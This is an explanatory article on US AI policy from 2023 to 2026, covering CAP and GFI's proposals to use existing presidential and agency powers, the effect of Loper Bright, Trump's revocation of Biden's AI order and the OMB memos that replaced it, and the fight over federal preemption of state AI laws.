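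A model that an American company builds and runs in the United States seems to fail this last test. Shaw and colleagues suggested that it might pass if the company trained or ran the model on foreign-made chips. The president could then try to block payments and other transactions related to the model. They presented this as a question for the administration to explore, and noted that other scholars thought the law could reach many domestic businesses because the world economy is interconnected.

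The argument confuses the source of a threat with the source of a component. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the danger comes from what the model can do and from the person using it, wherever the chips were made. A court that accepted the argument would also have to explain why the same reasoning did not cover every American car or telephone with imported parts. If it did, the requirement of a foreign source would exclude very little.

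In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The ruling concerned what the president may do in an emergency and did not settle where a threat must come from, but it makes a broad reading of the rest of the statute harder to defend.

To keep officials from discovering such problems during a crisis, CAP and GFI proposed that the National Security Council write a memorandum describing how AI might cause an emergency, the criteria that would trigger a response and the powers available. The chapter's examples include trading algorithms that all sell the same asset at once, AI that makes biological weapons easier to develop, and mass disinformation. They modeled the proposal on the National Response Plan, which the government developed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

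Besides IEEPA, the memorandum would cover these powers:

- The Constitution may allow the president to act without Congress to prevent imminent loss of life or damage to property.
- The Communications Act lets the president suspend or change the rules for devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, a category that includes smartphones.
- Procurement law lets agencies skip competitive bidding in an emergency, for example to hire a company that could help stop a destructive AI system.

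The plan would also set out how to assess a threat and how to notify Congress and the public. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could publish an opinion on whether the responses were lawful. That opinion may be the most useful part of the plan, because it would expose a weak legal theory, such as the one about chips, before a president relied on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a separate survey published the next month, also ranked the Defense Production Act and IEEPA among the promising sources of authority. It ranked the Communications Act power lower. Control over smartphones would do little about a model running in a data center.

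### Proposals for the agencies

The other four chapters concern AI that was already in use. The fact sheets published with the report, beginning with Shaw and colleagues' *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI*, match each proposal with a statute. One proposal from each chapter illustrates the range.

- **Labor.** Some employers use software to set pay, and workers may be unable to tell how it arrived at the amount. The Fair Labor Standards Act lets the Labor Department decide what pay records employers keep. Shaw wanted the department to require understandable records of automated pay decisions and regular reports from companies that use such software.
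- **Education.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Anna Rodriguez of GFI proposed guidance explaining how a school's AI could violate it, for instance by causing disproportionate discipline of students of color.
- **Housing.** Mortgage lenders use automated valuation models to estimate what a home is worth. Rodriguez wanted lenders to disclose this and let customers request an appraisal that was not automated. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sets quality standards for these models and lets regulators add any other factor they "determine to be appropriate".
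- **Finance.** The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people rights over reports that others use to judge them, including for promotion or dismissal. Todd Phillips and Conner wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to treat companies that sell workplace surveillance software as credit reporting agencies, which would have to comply with the act.

### After *Loper Bright*

The paper did not analyze the risk that its proposals would lose in court, and called such an analysis "a necessary precursor to action". It also predicted that the Supreme Court would limit or overturn *Chevron* deference, the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overturned it on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they must still respect discretion that Congress has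 clearly given to an agency.

The ruling affected some proposals more than others. The housing proposal relies on words that expressly leave a choice to regulators, and the labor proposal relies on a power to prescribe records. The finance proposal, however, depends on whether a surveillance software company fits the statutory definition of a credit reporting agency, and courts would no longer give the CFPB's view special weight.

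Another proposal from the finance chapter looks even more vulnerable. Phillips and Conner suggested that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, could designate major AI suppliers as "financial market utilities" if markets came to depend on them, and then do the same for the cloud companies behind them, such as Amazon and Microsoft. They admitted that this might seem "incongruous", because AI suppliers do not process payments or settle trades. Under *Chevron*, the council could have argued that its reading of the law was reasonable, but after *Loper Bright* it would have to convince a judge that its reading was the best one.

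The White House proposals relied less on *Chevron*, since Congress had given those powers to the president directly and in broad terms. The major questions doctrine was the greater danger to them, and it had already helped defeat the vaccine order.

Agencies would have faced other obstacles even if they had won in court. Axios pointed out that they were already short of staff and money, and that a Republican administration could undo their work. The shortage was evident from the history of the lists, since an agency that had not managed to describe its powers over AI was poorly placed to write new rules with them. CAP and GFI themselves noted that workplace safety standards take an unusually long time to write.

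### What agencies did before January 2025

Several agencies took steps that matched the menu, mostly by issuing guidance. In September 2024 OMB told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one AI vendor, as the White House chapter had recommended. In October the CFPB said in a circular that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover the files and algorithmic scores that outside companies compile on workers. In November the Education Department's civil rights office published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with examples under Title VI and other laws. Regulators had also completed the rule on home valuation models that summer, but they let lenders design their own controls, while Rodriguez had asked for specific minimum standards.

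It is unclear how much of this CAP and GFI caused. Regulators had proposed the valuation rule in 2023, and OMB had promised its purchasing guidance in M-24-10. The CFPB is the agency they are most likely to have influenced, because its director, Rohit Chopra, was on the program for the report's launch event. But that shows only that the bureau had reason to know of the proposal.

The larger White House ideas made less progress. The public text of Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI contains no emergency plan of the kind CAP described. In September, Commerce proposed a rule under section 705 that would have made developers report every quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months. Officials could have asked follow-up questions on any topic, which is close to the broad inquiry CAP had in mind, but a company's plans would have triggered the duty to report,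 not models it had already released. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when Bullock expected it to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it.

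## The revocation of Biden's order and CAP's response, 2025

Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, and he revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then agencies had finished most of the work the order assigned them. In October 2024, the White House announced that they had completed all of the more than one hundred tasks due in the order's first year.

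The White House made this count itself, and it counted a report or a request for information the same as a regulation. Some of the results were substantial. Companies had sent the Commerce Department their safety test results, their plans to train powerful models and details of their computing clusters. A new AI Safety Institute at Commerce had begun testing major models before release, under agreements with two developers. HHS had issued one rule on the transparency of predictive algorithms in certified health software and another requiring health care providers to take steps against discrimination by the AI tools they use. The government had also hired more than 250 AI specialists. Much of the rest was guidance, for example on tenant screening and AI in food assistance programs.

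### Nelson's statement and Trump's reasons

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online edition of part of the U.S. Code, it was item (ggg) in section 2, which makes it the 59th entry on the list of revocations.

Alondra Nelson responded for CAP the same day in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. She asked whether it had been "too much to ask AI developers for transparency" about safety testing, or to ask agencies to uphold standards against cybersecurity and other risks. She called the repeal politically motivated, "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires", and objected that it came with "no thoughtful replacement". She said the repeal would leave the public "unprotected from the risks and harms of AI" and therefore unable to enjoy the benefits.

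Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that some existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". But he did not identify a provision of Biden's order that had held anyone back. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with Biden's order, which required companies to report on their most powerful models but did not require permission to train or sell them.

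Nelson was right that there was no replacement. Trump's January 23 order gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and put no duties on developers. Her charge about motive is harder to assess. Trump was keeping a campaign promise, which is political in the ordinary sense, but her statement included no evidence that he was repaying anyone.

### What ended and what lasted

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explained that revoking the order canceled Biden's instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done to follow them. The HHS rules, for instance, rested on health care laws, and the department would have to change the rules itself.

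The reporting duty for AI developers was much easier to undo, because it came from Biden's order and Commerce had not finished its rule on quarterly reports. Nelson's complaint about safety-test transparency therefore described an immediate loss.

M-24-10, OMB's memorandum on the government's own use of AI, stayed in force for another ten weeks. Trump told OMB to revise it and M-24-18, its companion memorandum on buying AI, within 60 days. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. If agencies could not immediately change something that conflicted with the new policy, they were to grant "all available exemptions" until they could, as far as the law allowed. M-24-10 already let chief AI officers waive its safeguards, so agencies could have weakened it considerably before OMB replaced it.

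OMB could not simply cancel the memorandum, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires it to give agencies guidance on AI. Russell Vought, who was OMB director again, issued a new memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). He told agencies to adopt AI faster but kept much of the old system of safeguards. The new memorandum is dated April 3, ten days after Trump's deadline. OMB released it on April 7 with a new purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government's Use of AI* (2025).

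| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Threshold | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action | The same |
| Presumed uses | Two lists, including election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent | One list of 15 categories, without those two uses |
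| Testing and impact assessment | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Telling people that AI contributed to an adverse decision | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI | No such practice |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Only in pilot programs, "when possible" |
| Discrimination | A separate duty to monitor and mitigate it | Part of the impact assessment and general monitoring |
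| Who can find that a listed use is exempt | The chief AI officer | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer, with a public summary | The same, on the same main grounds |
| Deadline for existing systems | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Decisions on benefits are still on the list. If the agency in the earlier example uses a model's score as a principal basis for deciding disability claims, it must test the model, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who use it. A claimant can still appeal to a person, "when appropriate". But the agency no longer has to tell claimants that AI contributed to a denial, and those who do not know this have less reason to challenge the score. This was a clear defeat for CAP, which had largely won its request for direct notice in 2024.

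Vought also loosened the exemption that had worried CAP most. Another official can now decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, although the chief AI officer may overrule that decision. Vought encouraged agencies to give responsibility for accepting risks to the officials accountable for a program's results. Those officials know the program best but also have the most to lose from a delay.

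Brookings concluded that OMB had reinforced Biden's system instead of dismantling it. This is a fair description of the offices and procedures, but the Brookings comparison did not mention that OMB had dropped notice and the general opt-out. It also described public disclosure of waivers as new, though M-24-10 had already required it.

The purchasing memorandum was stricter than its predecessor in at least one way, barring vendors from using nonpublic government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Brookings cautioned that such rules usually bind vendors only once agencies write them into contracts or purchasing regulations.

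Nelson's claim that the public would be unprotected was therefore too broad. The government kept most safeguards for its own AI, though agencies that had missed the old deadline were given 16 more months. Civil rights and consumer protection laws still applied to private companies. Her warning was more accurate about the developers of the most powerful models, who no longer had to report their test results to the government.

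### CAP turns to the states

On May 14, 2025, a House committee approved a budget proposal that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. CAP, which had spent two years asking the federal government to do more about AI, now defended the states against federal action.

Conner argued against the moratorium in a CAP article, *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025). He accepted that preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is sometimes appropriate, but said Congress usually does this by setting a federal rule, and the moratorium would have set none. He contrasted it with Section 230, the 1990s law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed that law after courts had reached conflicting decisions, and nobody had shown a comparable conflict over AI.

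Supporters of the moratorium pointed to thousands of AI bills in state legislatures. Conner replied that most bills fail, and cited a tracker that listed only five broad laws on private companies' use of AI. Colorado's law, which had drawn the fiercest criticism, was not due to take full effect until February 2026. He also thought that Congress would learn which rules worked from states' different approaches.

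In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to a program that helps states extend broadband service. He described the moratorium as a voluntary condition on $500 million in new money. Conner and his CAP colleague Nicole Alvarez disputed this in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The restriction covered money made available under "this section", which they took to mean the whole law that created the $42.45 billion program. The bill also let Commerce take back grants from states that did not comply. The Institute for Law & AI agreed that this power clearly applied to the entire program.

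A new draft on June 27 fixed nearly all of the problems CAP had identified, though CAP still saw some ambiguity. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

CAP's November report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the limits of budget legislation, and did not treat the vote as proof that senators opposed preemption. The Senate version, for instance, did not exempt criminal law, so it could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. CAP wanted Congress to set minimum protections and let states go further, as the Clean Air Act does for pollution.

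The administration had also put pressure on states through its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It told OMB to work with agencies so that they would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025). CAP's November report discussed the plan only briefly, citing the administration's concern about "burdensome AI regulations" as evidence that preemption remained a priority for Trump.

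### The legal case against the December order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Republicans had failed to put preemption into the annual defense bill. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and told agencies to consider restricting other grants. According to EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission would develop a disclosure standard, and the FTC would explain when state laws requiring changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs" might conflict with federal consumer law.

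In *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, written for CAP, Conner called the order unconstitutional, arguing that only Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws. He conceded that Trump had not claimed to cancel any state law directly. The government can ask a court to strike down a state law without overriding it by decree, so Conner's argument is weaker against the task force than his language suggests.

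The task force would still need a legal argument, and Conner thought the likely one, based on the dormant commerce clause, was weak. Under this doctrine, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has not acted. In September, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had proposed using it against state AI laws. Conner quoted the Institute for Law & AI, which had studied a leaked draft of the order and found the argument "legally meritless" against the state laws named in the draft.

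The funding restrictions are easier to challenge in court. Conner predicted that states would sue at once if agencies withheld grants because of state AI laws. Congress controls federal spending, and five months earlier the Senate had refused to attach this kind of condition to broadband money. That vote would make it harder for the administration to show that Congress had approved the condition, though it would not decide a case.

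Conner thought the order might work even if it failed in court. A lawsuit can last for years, and a legislature might drop a bill to avoid the cost of a lawsuit or the risk of losing grants. He also disputed a promise by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that laws on child safety and data centers were safe. Trump had exempted them only from the preemption law he wanted his advisers to draft for Congress. The order did not stop the task force from suing over them in the meantime.

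CAP had also wanted to use federal grants to influence states. But the condition it proposed in August 2023 would have applied to the automated systems a grant paid for, while Trump's would punish a state for laws that might be unrelated to broadband. In addition, CAP's 2024 version was limited to grants where the law allowed such conditions.

### The argument for one national standard

Supporters of preemption see state AI laws as a national problem. A company that offers one AI model nationwide may find it impractical to build a different version for each state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, warned in congressional testimony that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argued in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No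 Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) that the United States could not compete with China's coordinated national strategy if American companies faced conflicting state rules.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, defended the December order in *An America First Federal AI Framework*. It objected most to Colorado's law, which it said would push companies to build political ideas about diversity into their models. Yet it wanted lawsuits and funding limits to target only the worst state laws, and it praised transparency and child safety measures in Utah and Arkansas. It also asked Congress to require AI companies to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a requirement close to the transparency Nelson had defended in January.

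CAP answered that businesses already deal with different laws in different states, and that technology companies had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single standard. It acknowledged that small companies' worries about compliance costs "may not be baseless". CAP's argument that few state laws existed will also weaken as states pass more of them, which Conner urged them to do. But the case for a national standard mainly supports having Congress write one, and gives much less support to a president who wants to discourage state laws before one exists.

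### Preemption and licensing in 2026

CAP continued to oppose preemption in 2026, holding an event in April called "Preemption of State AI Laws Is Not the Path Forward". Preemption was no longer only a Republican idea by June, when Democrat Lori Trahan joined Republican Jay Obernolte in proposing a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

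That month Trump also set up a voluntary program for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and said it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August, Conner argued in CAP's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the program was voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

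Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but objected that Trump had acted without "explicit statutory authority". He thought Congress might need to let presidents restrict dangerous models temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This proposal fits CAP's 2023 request that the president have the means to turn such systems off. His objection fits less well with CAP's legal approach in 2024, when it looked for emergency powers over AI in laws that never mention the technology.
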